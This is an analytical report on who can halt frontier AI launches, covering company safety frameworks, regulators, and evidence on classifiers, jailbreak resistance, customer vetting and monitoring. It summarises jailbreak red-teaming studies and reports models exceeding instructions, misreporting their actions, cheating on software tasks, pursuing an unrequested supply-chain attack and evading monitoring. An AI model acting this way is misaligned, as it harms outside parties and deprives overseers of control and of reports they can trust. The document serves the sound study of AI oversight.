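Amodei said no particular incident had led Anthropic to postpone training, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Business Today's *Why Anthropic is slowing down its next AI model* describes how the company was using the time. Anthropic had moved dozens of people from training and running models to security, alignment and monitoring, and was increasing the number to well over 100. It had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, set up restricted computing environments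 to make its weights harder to steal, and replaced some outside software with its own. It was also reviewing its training data and continuing smaller research projects.

Anthropic also began an experiment to slow the use of each new model in building the next. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to make future models more capable, though safety and security research is exempt. The rule gives reviewers time to find problems before the model can influence later ones, but it doesn't by itself delay a public launch.

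### What the delays cost

Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's pace partly supports him. METR worked inside the company from August 12 to October 29 and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that estimate is right, six weeks' progress in late 2026 equaled about twelve weeks' progress in 2025. But Anthropic lost less than six weeks' progress, because it postponed one large training run while other research continued.

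Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches points out that the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at the close, which forced some funds to buy it, so the announcement may have had little to do with the rise.

The newsletter's better argument is that Anthropic released the products that would bring in money that quarter on schedule, while postponing work that outsiders couldn't see. Anthropic had also told investors about the training delay on October 26, in the risk section of its prospectus, five weeks before Amodei presented it to the public as a safety measure. The prospectus warned that safety work could slow the company relative to competitors and reduce revenue. The delay can be both a business risk and a safety measure. The earlier disclosure makes it harder to argue that Anthropic invented the delay for publicity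 in November, but it also shows that the essay announced less new caution than the headlines suggested.

Tech Trenches also objects that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied and where to draw the line between safety research and capability research. It saw no sign of anyone checking compliance with the 14-day rule. Mowshowitz doubts Anthropic's judgment more than its honesty. He finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks the company can build AI safely, or of how it would realise that it couldn't.

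Others thought the measures were far too small. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, who wants to ban AI that is "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei also proposed new laws in his essay, but he rejected a complete pause. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both kept releasing their most advanced models after calling for a slower pace, and that the companies said they meant to slow the work, not stop it.

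### Veto or longer delay

Restricting access, as both companies had done for models with dangerous hacking skills, would not have fixed the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI can vet customers' intentions, but an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did is a problem for honest customers too. Classifiers wouldn't have helped much either, because they detect forbidden subjects and an agent can overstep during ordinary office work. OpenAI's monitoring of customers' tasks could catch some of this behaviour, though sometimes only after the damage was done. The company mostly had to change the model itself, which takes longer than adding a safeguard around it.

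Anthropic faced a more familiar problem, because its classifiers had failed to meet a standard and engineers could improve them without retraining the model. The hold is a real setback if it lasts for months, but Anthropic designed it to end in a launch, so the review is still changing the launch rather than stopping it, though it is taking longer than usual.

GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to a veto. The model was better at finishing difficult tasks and OpenAI had planned a month for its launch, but the company gave up the launch because of safety tests. It did not promise to release the same model after repairs. As of December, GPT-6.2 Astra is on sale and there is little reason to expect OpenAI ever to release GPT-6.1 Astra, so "canceled" now describes it better than "held".

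However, the veto delayed the product line by only a few weeks. OpenAI had said it would keep refining the underlying model, and GPT-6.2 Astra may be the result, although OpenAI has not confirmed this. If it is, the review led OpenAI to train the model further and release the repaired version under a new number. Safety staff still kept the faulty version from customers. But the review would have produced a better model, much as earlier reviews produced better classifiers, and the new model had a reporting fault of its own.

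Neither case shows whether reviewers could have stopped a launch that the chief executive wanted. Amodei announced Anthropic's hold himself and presented it as his company's choice. OpenAI's leaders may have been reluctant at first to accept the safety team's advice, or they may have agreed at once because the model already on sale was good enough. Refusing a launch with no older product to fall back on would be a harder test, and Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022 is still the clearest example of a company doing that.

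The end of Anthropic's hold could provide better evidence. If the company publishes its standard and the classifiers' results, outsiders can see whether the safeguards improved or the company lowered its standard. Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have evaluators inside Anthropic with "employee-like access", so they might be able to check even if the company keeps the details private. But Mowshowitz says that AI companies have not given such evaluators all the access the phrase implies, partly to protect trade secrets. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its study of the company's pace.

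## Who may stop a launch, and what the written rules tell them

At Anthropic and OpenAI, senior executives make the final launch decision after safety staff have tested the model and advised them. The companies' safety frameworks list the safeguards that a dangerous model needs and sometimes require them to be in place before launch, but they never require anyone to cancel a model. A committee of OpenAI's board can halt a release, and the European Union can take a model off its market. New AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly require companies to publish and report information.

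### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra under its *Preparedness Framework*, written in April 2025. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and deals only with harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model reaches the High capability threshold in any of these areas, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases the model.

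The specific requirements differ by area. For biology, OpenAI must guard against misuse and protect the weights. For cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against the model causing harm on its own, and needs them before using the model widely inside the company. For self-improvement, the only specific safeguard listed at High is better security. When OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High in self-improvement, this rule gave it a reason to protect the model from theft but little reason to restrict customers.

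The rule for Critical models is much stricter: OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards good enough for them. But OpenAI writes the specifications, so it can end a halt by deciding which safeguards are needed and then building them.

In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was still rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023. Two weeks later, OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model and announced the same day that the safeguards were sufficient for a launch. It had paused some work in August, but it never reported a period when the model was officially Critical and the safeguards were missing, so the rule requiring a full halt never clearly applied.

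Anthropic's rules are looser. In the version of its policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic set thresholds for four abilities:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known biological or chemical weapons
- replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones
- sabotaging important work in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely
- automating research, above all AI research

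For each threshold, the policy contains Anthropic's own plan and a stricter recommendation for the whole industry. For new biological weapons, for example, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of request. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not reliably jailbreak its model or cause a catastrophe by stealing it. Anthropic doesn't commit to following the recommendations if other companies ignore them.

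The policy requires Anthropic to delay a release in only two situations, and both depend on its competitors and on a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. The policy therefore didn't clearly require the hold that Amodei disclosed in November. Anthropic had promised to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, but Amodei said more capable models needed a higher standard.

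Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is closer to OpenAI's rule for High. When a model reaches a "critical capability level" for misuse, staff write a safety case. Google may make the model generally available only after a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. The framework doesn't require Google to abandon the model if the safety case remains inadequate.

### Why these rules rarely lead to a refusal

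After examining the safeguards, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend the launch, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest better ones or different release conditions. The framework's list of options doesn't include recommending that OpenAI never release the model. A reviewer who believed that no safeguard would be enough could come close by proposing very narrow conditions, such as use only inside the company. But OpenAI instructs the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

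If everyone follows this procedure, each round of review ends either in a launch or in a list of repairs. A model with a fault that nobody can fix stays on hold until a successor replaces it, and nobody has to decide to cancel it. Something similar happened to GPT-6.1 Astra. One day after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still described GPT-6.1 Astra as delayed rather than cancelled, naming it as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards".

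The rules also help launches stay on schedule. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. It also expects most launches to reuse existing safeguards and need few new ones.

These features are sensible, but they would produce a long record of launches with added safeguards whether OpenAI's reviewers were powerful or weak.

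The bigger flaw is that the standard is vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, calls the new structure more sensible than the old one but objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance. It concludes that the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment". This criticism is fair, because a reviewer who thinks the remaining risk is too high has no number to cite, and an executive who disagrees can call the risk sufficiently small without breaking any rule.

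Anthropic has moved further from fixed requirements. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on all its public models and some internal ones. It doesn't have to publish one with each launch, though it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. In a Risk Report, Anthropic has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and why. This leaves its decision-makers freer to refuse a model that has every planned safeguard, or to release one that falls short of what Anthropic recommends for the industry.

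### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI

| Role | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk | Internal experts | Staff who report on capabilities and safeguards |
| Advise | Other employees and usually trusted outsiders | Safety Advisory Group |
| Decide | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership |
| Oversee | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Safety and Security Committee |
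| Can refuse after the executives agree | Board and trust, when the case relies heavily on comparisons with competitors | Safety and Security Committee |

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving launches on the basis of the risk assessment, so an officer who wanted to refuse one could make a good case from the policy's text. But the officer and the chief executive make the final determination together, and the policy has no procedure for settling a disagreement between them. The officer is also not very independent, as an employee who makes judgment calls on unclear parts of the policy and joins the chief executive in proposing changes to it.

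Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust usually learn of the launch decision after it has been made. The trust is meant to represent the public's interests alongside those of Anthropic's stockholders. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a post about the company's first framework, quotes Anthropic's description of the five trustees as insulated from any financial interest in the company. Anthropic planned for the trust to elect a majority of the board within four years. The trust's most important power over launches is indirect, through electing directors who can replace the chief executive.

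One commenter on that post argued that the board could lawfully dismiss the chief executive in the public interest, even at a huge cost to shareholders, but doubted that the trust would be a meaningful check in practice. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. That makes the trust better informed but doesn't let it block an ordinary launch.

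Outside reviewers of the Risk Reports can't block a launch either. Anthropic must get an outside review if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Williams and Freund call that level of capability "a very high bar". The reviewers see a nearly complete report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may publicly criticise Anthropic's conclusions, which could embarrass the company.

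About once a year, a separate outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether it made good decisions. At least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Reports, and staff can report possible violations anonymously. Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly.

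OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from different parts of the company. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the group's recommendations as "targeted". OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them, so the group has no veto. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, which makes it harder for executives to overrule the group unnoticed. But outsiders don't get the same summary, and OpenAI doesn't have to announce that it rejected a recommendation.

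The Safety and Security Committee has much more power. It can require safeguards or halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. OpenAI accepted these conditions in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose its plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a public purpose as well as profit. The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, so it doesn't report to the executives whose launches it reviews.

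This is the clearest veto at any of the three companies, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee has used it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press that autumn that the committee could request a delay until OpenAI met certain conditions. He declined to say whether it had halted a release or forced a change, because its proceedings are confidential. Public accounts of the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra attribute it to the safety team, not the committee. In 2024, two committee members publicly defended the testing of o1 after anonymous staff complained about it.

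Refusals may be rare because executives drop doubtful launches that they expect the committee to block, in which case the veto works without anyone using it. The committee may also have simply accepted whatever the executives proposed. Its silence is consistent with both explanations, but outsiders could begin to tell which is true if it published even just the number of launches it had delayed.

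OpenAI has also added decisions before the launch. In November 2026, it described three stages of a model's life (research, use by employees and release to customers) and said a model needs a safety review to advance from one to the next. The advisory group and the committee "may" take part, so their involvement doesn't seem automatic. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this. OpenAI would lose less by refusing a model early than by refusing it late, but the public would be less likely to hear about an early refusal.

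Google DeepMind's 2025 framework leaves the launch decision to corporate governance bodies made up of people inside Google. As at the other two companies, one group runs the tests and another approves the launch.

### When competitors lower the standard

A company that delays a dangerous model may achieve little if a competitor sells a similar one without safeguards. OpenAI therefore reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must publicly announce the change, judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

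The clause makes sense for a single release. If criminals can already use an unprotected model, blocking the same requests on an equally capable one will prevent few crimes. But being safer than a competitor with almost no safeguards is a very low standard, and each company could use the others' reductions to justify its own. The requirement to announce a change is useful because outsiders would see this happening.

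OpenAI can also take competitors into account without announcing it. Whenever its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the existing risk from other companies' models. When OpenAI published gpt-oss, it likewise argued that the model added little to what people could already do with Chinese open-weight models. Google DeepMind's framework has a broader reservation. The company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

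Anthropic made the most controversial change in February 2026, when it replaced a pledge in its 2024 policy with narrower ones. It had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. By its own description, the 2024 policy committed it to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did.

Anthropic said it had hoped its thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act together. They mostly hadn't, partly because Anthropic couldn't tell whether its models had crossed the thresholds. Even a long laboratory trial it had supported gave ambiguous results, and by the time such a trial ended, more powerful models were available. Meanwhile, the US government had prioritized competitiveness and economic growth.

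Anthropic also thought that one company alone might be unable to build the safeguards required at higher levels. It cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, considered it "currently not possible" to secure a model's weights against the most capable state attackers. Anthropic could have defined the higher safeguards in a way that was easy to meet, but thought this would violate the spirit of the policy. Its main argument was that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier.

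Many people in the industry accept the premise, including the more than 1,200 employees who, Axios reported, signed the July petition against slowing down alone. But Anthropic's argument is strongest for a long halt in training, which could make a company lose its place at the frontier, and much weaker for delaying a finished model's release by a few weeks, since the company can continue its safety research with the model in the meantime.

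Anthropic now promises to delay development and release in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model that could automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, though it may stop waiting if it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. It will then wait until its own measures are at least as good.

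Neither promise covers the most likely case. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research and a competitor with weak safeguards is two months behind, the policy doesn't require a delay, because Anthropic has no secure lead and not all its competitors are careful. If a competitor introduces a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

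If Anthropic goes ahead largely because competitors would create the danger anyway, the policy requires both the board and the trust to approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The policy has replaced the old pledge to wait with a requirement that more people agree waiting would be pointless. This is a real check if the directors and trustees are independent, but they can approve a launch that the old policy would have stopped.

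Anthropic may soon have to decide whether its promises to delay apply. One way to cross the threshold is for AI progress to become twice as fast as its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed significantly to the research, with automated research a plausible cause and the acceleration likely to continue. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled in a year doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because it covers a narrower kind of progress and uses a different baseline. But METR's researchers believed that AI's own help was much of the reason for the doubling, according to the Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

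Critics and defenders of the rewrite disagree about how much Anthropic had promised. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online discussion of the change, one participant noted that Karnofsky's explanation of if-then commitments relied on government action and discussed escape clauses, so it may never have implied that a company would pause alone. Another called this a good point but found it strange to read a promise to delay "if needed" as applying only when competitors delay too. The second participant's reading fits Anthropic's own description of the old policy better.

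Anthropic's reasons are serious, and it was better to admit the problem openly than to keep a promise it expected to break. But the company had met the ASL-3 requirements at what it called reasonable cost, and it removed the pledge before reaching the levels where keeping it might have been very expensive, so nobody will learn whether it would have kept the pledge then. Anthropic has continued to hold models back since the change. In April 2026, it added a statement that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and in November it held its new models although competitors were close behind. However, its leaders could decide differently next time.

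### Who outside the companies can refuse

| Authority | Main duties for developers | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| US federal government | No general duty to pass a safety test before launch | Used export controls to suspend two models in June 2026 |
| California | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents | None, but the state can seek fines |
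| New York, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | None, but the state can seek fines |
| Illinois | Disclose safety practices | No known power to block |

The European Union has the strongest standing power. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can tell the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, limit the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. These powers took effect in August 2026. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to launch, so the Commission is more likely to act after Europeans have started using a model. It also can't stop a developer from selling the model in the United States.

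In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes the California, New York and Illinois laws, by contrast, as transparency legislation, which Anthropic supported because legislators couldn't yet tell what form the risks would take. New York's legislature had first passed a stricter bill, which would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state dropped that ban from the final law.

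Requiring companies to publish their frameworks can still make the frameworks harder to ignore. California requires large developers to follow the rules they publish, so a company could be fined for going ahead with a launch that its framework requires it to delay. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with California's law and the EU's code of practice. But companies still write their own rules, and if one replaces a firm promise to delay with a looser one and publishes the change, California has less to enforce. The law therefore encourages companies to be honest about their frameworks, but it may also encourage them to promise less.

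Auditors and evaluators can't block a launch either. They can report that a company ignored its rules or underestimated a risk, and a critical report might persuade its board, its customers or a regulator to act. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can insist that OpenAI respect the powers of its safety committee, but the committee decides when to use those powers.

The US government has shown that it can stop a model, but the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 relied on export law and gave no reasons. Amodei wants Congress to create a dedicated power, and argues that the government should block or reverse a release that doesn't meet high safety standards. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify as safe.

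Under Amodei's proposal, qualified outsiders would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations under government inspection. If the testers found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model. Amodei would limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Officials would therefore have to justify a refusal with test results, which they did not publish in June.

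His proposal would also remove Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pledge. A company that waits alone may lose customers to a less careful competitor, but it loses much less if the same rule stops both. Amodei went further in his November 30 essay, which called for the government to slow development by blocking the training or release of models that cross certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This would require American developers to follow the kind of rule that Anthropic no longer promises to follow alone.

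## How well the safeguards work that take the place of a refusal

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can all sell a dangerous model once they judge its safeguards sufficient, which is sound only if the safeguards lower the risk enough. The evidence is strongest for classifiers that block help with biological and chemical weapons. People have spent thousands of hours attacking them, and experts now need hours instead of minutes to defeat the best ones. The evidence is weaker for vetting customers and monitoring their use, and all these measures work less well against a model that misbehaves on its own.

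### Classifiers

Much of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two classifiers. One checks the user's request. The other checks the answer as the model writes it and continually estimates how likely the finished answer is to be harmful, so the system can cut it off midway. Anthropic sets the threshold at which the system blocks an answer. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless questions.

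For the first test, Anthropic set the limit for refusing a request very low. It invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, and about 183 took an active part. Anthropic offered them up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on this, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic to Claude, which was too much for a commercial product.

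Anthropic then built a practical version and tested it with automated attacks on questions about chemical weapons. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 86 percent to less than 5 percent. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 percent. These are good results, but the 183 people in the impressive human test attacked only the earlier, less practical version.

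In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had people attack more practical systems and counted a flaw as high-risk if an attack got useful answers to more than five of eight weapons questions.

| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk flaws | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system with separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
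| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Newest system, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The newest system uses much less compute because a simple detector inside the model checks all traffic and sends only about 5.5 percent of it to a full classifier. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system without finding a universal jailbreak.

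It is less certain that the newest system is the hardest to break, because testers found so few flaws. If it were as weak as the older system, testers would find about four flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would still find one or none about 12 percent of the time. The combined results for the three newer systems are better evidence of progress, with 8 flaws in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older system's rate.

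Bounty testers can also miss jailbreaks that better attackers would find. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system in the third row of the table, but experts outside the bounty programme found one with automated tools and a lot of effort.

A refusal rate of one in 2,000 requests understates the effect on people with scientific questions, who receive most of the refusals. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable increase in refusals for chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their internal detector flagged more harmless science than a separate classifier did. These systems also covered only a narrow set of weapons questions. The much broader safeguards on Claude Fable 5 intervened in up to 5 percent of sessions.

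### How long the experts need

AISI has tested safeguards from several companies, so its results don't depend on a developer's own bounty program. In May 2024, it got harmful answers from four models in 90 to 100 percent of cases when it repeated basic attacks five times, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes real improvement between two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier model and more than 7 hours on the later one. But AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report published in The Star in May 2026, said that the institute's red team had recently got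 hacking advice from the newest version of ChatGPT in about six hours.

A government expert needs roughly a working day to get past the best safeguards. A novice would need far longer, and AISI also warns that an answer can break a company's rules without being accurate or usable. But hours of expert work are a poor measure of security once software can do the work. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

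The protection is also very uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk that FAR.AI published, the head of AISI's red team described a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. *State of Jailbreaks* credits the improvement to companies' investment in safeguards, not to more capable models. AISI's data support this, since differences in capability explained less than 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

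In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tested four leading models from different developers under the same conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. It broke xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each.

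A cost of $14,000 would deter a casual attacker but not a well-funded criminal group. An attacker who gives up on Fable 5 can also switch to a model that is cheaper to attack, so strong safeguards on one model achieve less while a similarly capable model has weak safeguards. Grok 4.5's weakness also makes it unlikely that good safeguards explain why xAI has no known safety holds.

Developers may soon be easier to compare on hacking. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, released the first version of a common method for rating how severe jailbreaks are, according to Business Standard's *Explained*.

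### Vetting customers, and how soon others catch up

Restricted access avoids some of these problems because most attackers never reach the model. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) argues that more dangerous tools should have stricter checks on users, and that a developer who knows its users can also oversee what they do. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show how often vetting fails. Testers could measure this directly by applying with false credentials and counting how often they got access, much as red teams count successful jailbreaks.

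Access controls can also fail because of a company's own exemptions. Anthropic, for example, left its bioweapon classifiers off for contractors it hadn't screened well enough, and no test of the classifiers would have revealed that gap.

Even perfect vetting controls access only to the developer's own model, so it does little good once an open-weight model has the same abilities. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking. The gap was 6 to 10 months for open models from January to September 2025.

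The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and estimates of how far it trails Claude models depend on the test. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On AISI's 32-step simulated attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has more of them, but a real attacker needs a model that can sustain a long operation. A full attempt at the simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Claude model.

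Other testers gave both higher and lower estimates. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, a model about six months older. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 about as capable as leading American models in their own tests, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Graphistry also suggested that Z.ai might have trained GLM-5.2 on the answers of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't respond to Axios, and the claim remains unproven. If it is true, selling a model to the public can shorten the time before a model with similar abilities but no safeguards appears.

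If a lag of 4 to 7 months applied to Claude Mythos Preview, an open model with similar hacking skill would have arrived between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned against this kind of prediction because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that it still trailed the leading closed American models at hacking, even though it had generally scored higher than some of them on Moonshot's own benchmarks.

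Restricted access therefore protects people for months, not permanently. For hacking, a few months help a lot if defenders use the model to find flaws and users install the fixes. They help less for biology, since nobody can immunize people against a new pathogen in that time. AISI's estimate of the lag covers only hacking, so the delay in biology could be longer or shorter.

Vetting faces another difficulty in biology, where some of the most dangerous tools are small specialised models. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that AI coding agents could help people build or modify such tools themselves. Developers of open models can leave dangerous data out of training. In October 2026, AISI found that this worked well for protein models but that further training might undo it.

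### Catching misuse after release

Monitoring is supposed to catch whatever gets past the classifiers and the vetting, so its value depends on how quickly the company notices and acts. OpenAI can act before it is sure enough to ban someone, because it trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

Published figures on response times are hard to find. In OpenAI's September training incident, staff took hours after the alarm to stop the run, even though the company controlled every machine. Anthropic searched its contractors' unfiltered conversations only afterwards.

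Companies sometimes publish examples of misuse they have caught. These examples show that monitoring catches some misuse, but not what share. If a company bans twice as many accounts as the year before, it may have better detection or more attackers.

Known attacks are just as hard to interpret. Separate AI-assisted cyberattacks recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). If the attackers jailbroke a protected model, a safeguard failed, but if they used an open model, the attacks show only that the safeguards on Claude or ChatGPT don't protect against attacks made with open models.

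### When the model is the problem

As with GPT-6.1 Astra, neither classifiers nor vetting does much about a model that goes beyond its instructions. AISI learned this during a routine hacking test in 2026, when AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October, it published an investigation into why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for. Vetting made no difference, even though AISI, a government institute that tests dangerous models, was about as trustworthy a user as Anthropic could have picked.

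GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that FAR.AI couldn't jailbreak, but it attacked an off-limits system in more than half of OpenAI's tests. METR caught it cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment, according to Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. A reviewer who looked only at resistance to misuse would have missed this behavior and rated the model among the safest on the market.

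The remaining safeguards are training and monitoring. METR was reassured that OpenAI seemed to be detecting Sol's misconduct, but warned that future models might hide their misconduct better. That warning is already more pressing because GPT-6 Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when told to and attacked outsiders in AISI's simulations.

OpenAI could therefore make a much stronger case for Astra's safeguards against malicious customers than for its safeguards against Astra itself.

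### From blocked answers to prevented harm

None of these tests measures how many attacks the safeguards prevent. Sharma and colleagues tried to address this with a simple model in which an attacker must complete a series of steps and has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer for each. With ten steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. With twenty, it is about 0.004 percent. In this model, even a classifier that often fails protects well against long and difficult projects.

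Sharma and colleagues call their model illustrative, which seems right, because the result depends heavily on the assumptions. In the model, every step is equally hard and every answer is independent of the others, but an attacker with a working jailbreak can use it again. Many attackers also know some of the steps already, and one who needs help with only three has a 22 percent chance of getting all three answers.

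An uplift trial would give better evidence if it compared novices who had only the internet, novices who also had a protected model, and novices who had the internet and the same model without safeguards. The difference between the last two groups would show how much help the safeguards take away. Existing trials cover parts of this. AISI found that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. OpenAI gave novices the protected version of ChatGPT agent and found little or no benefit. Neither trial shows how much of the danger the safeguards removed.

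Even that trial would measure how much a model helps with a harmless or written task, not how many attacks the safeguards prevent. Biological attacks are so rare that several years without one would prove little about the safeguards. Cyberattacks are common enough to count, but investigators would need to know which model the attackers used, whether they had first tried one with safeguards, and whether they would have succeeded without AI.

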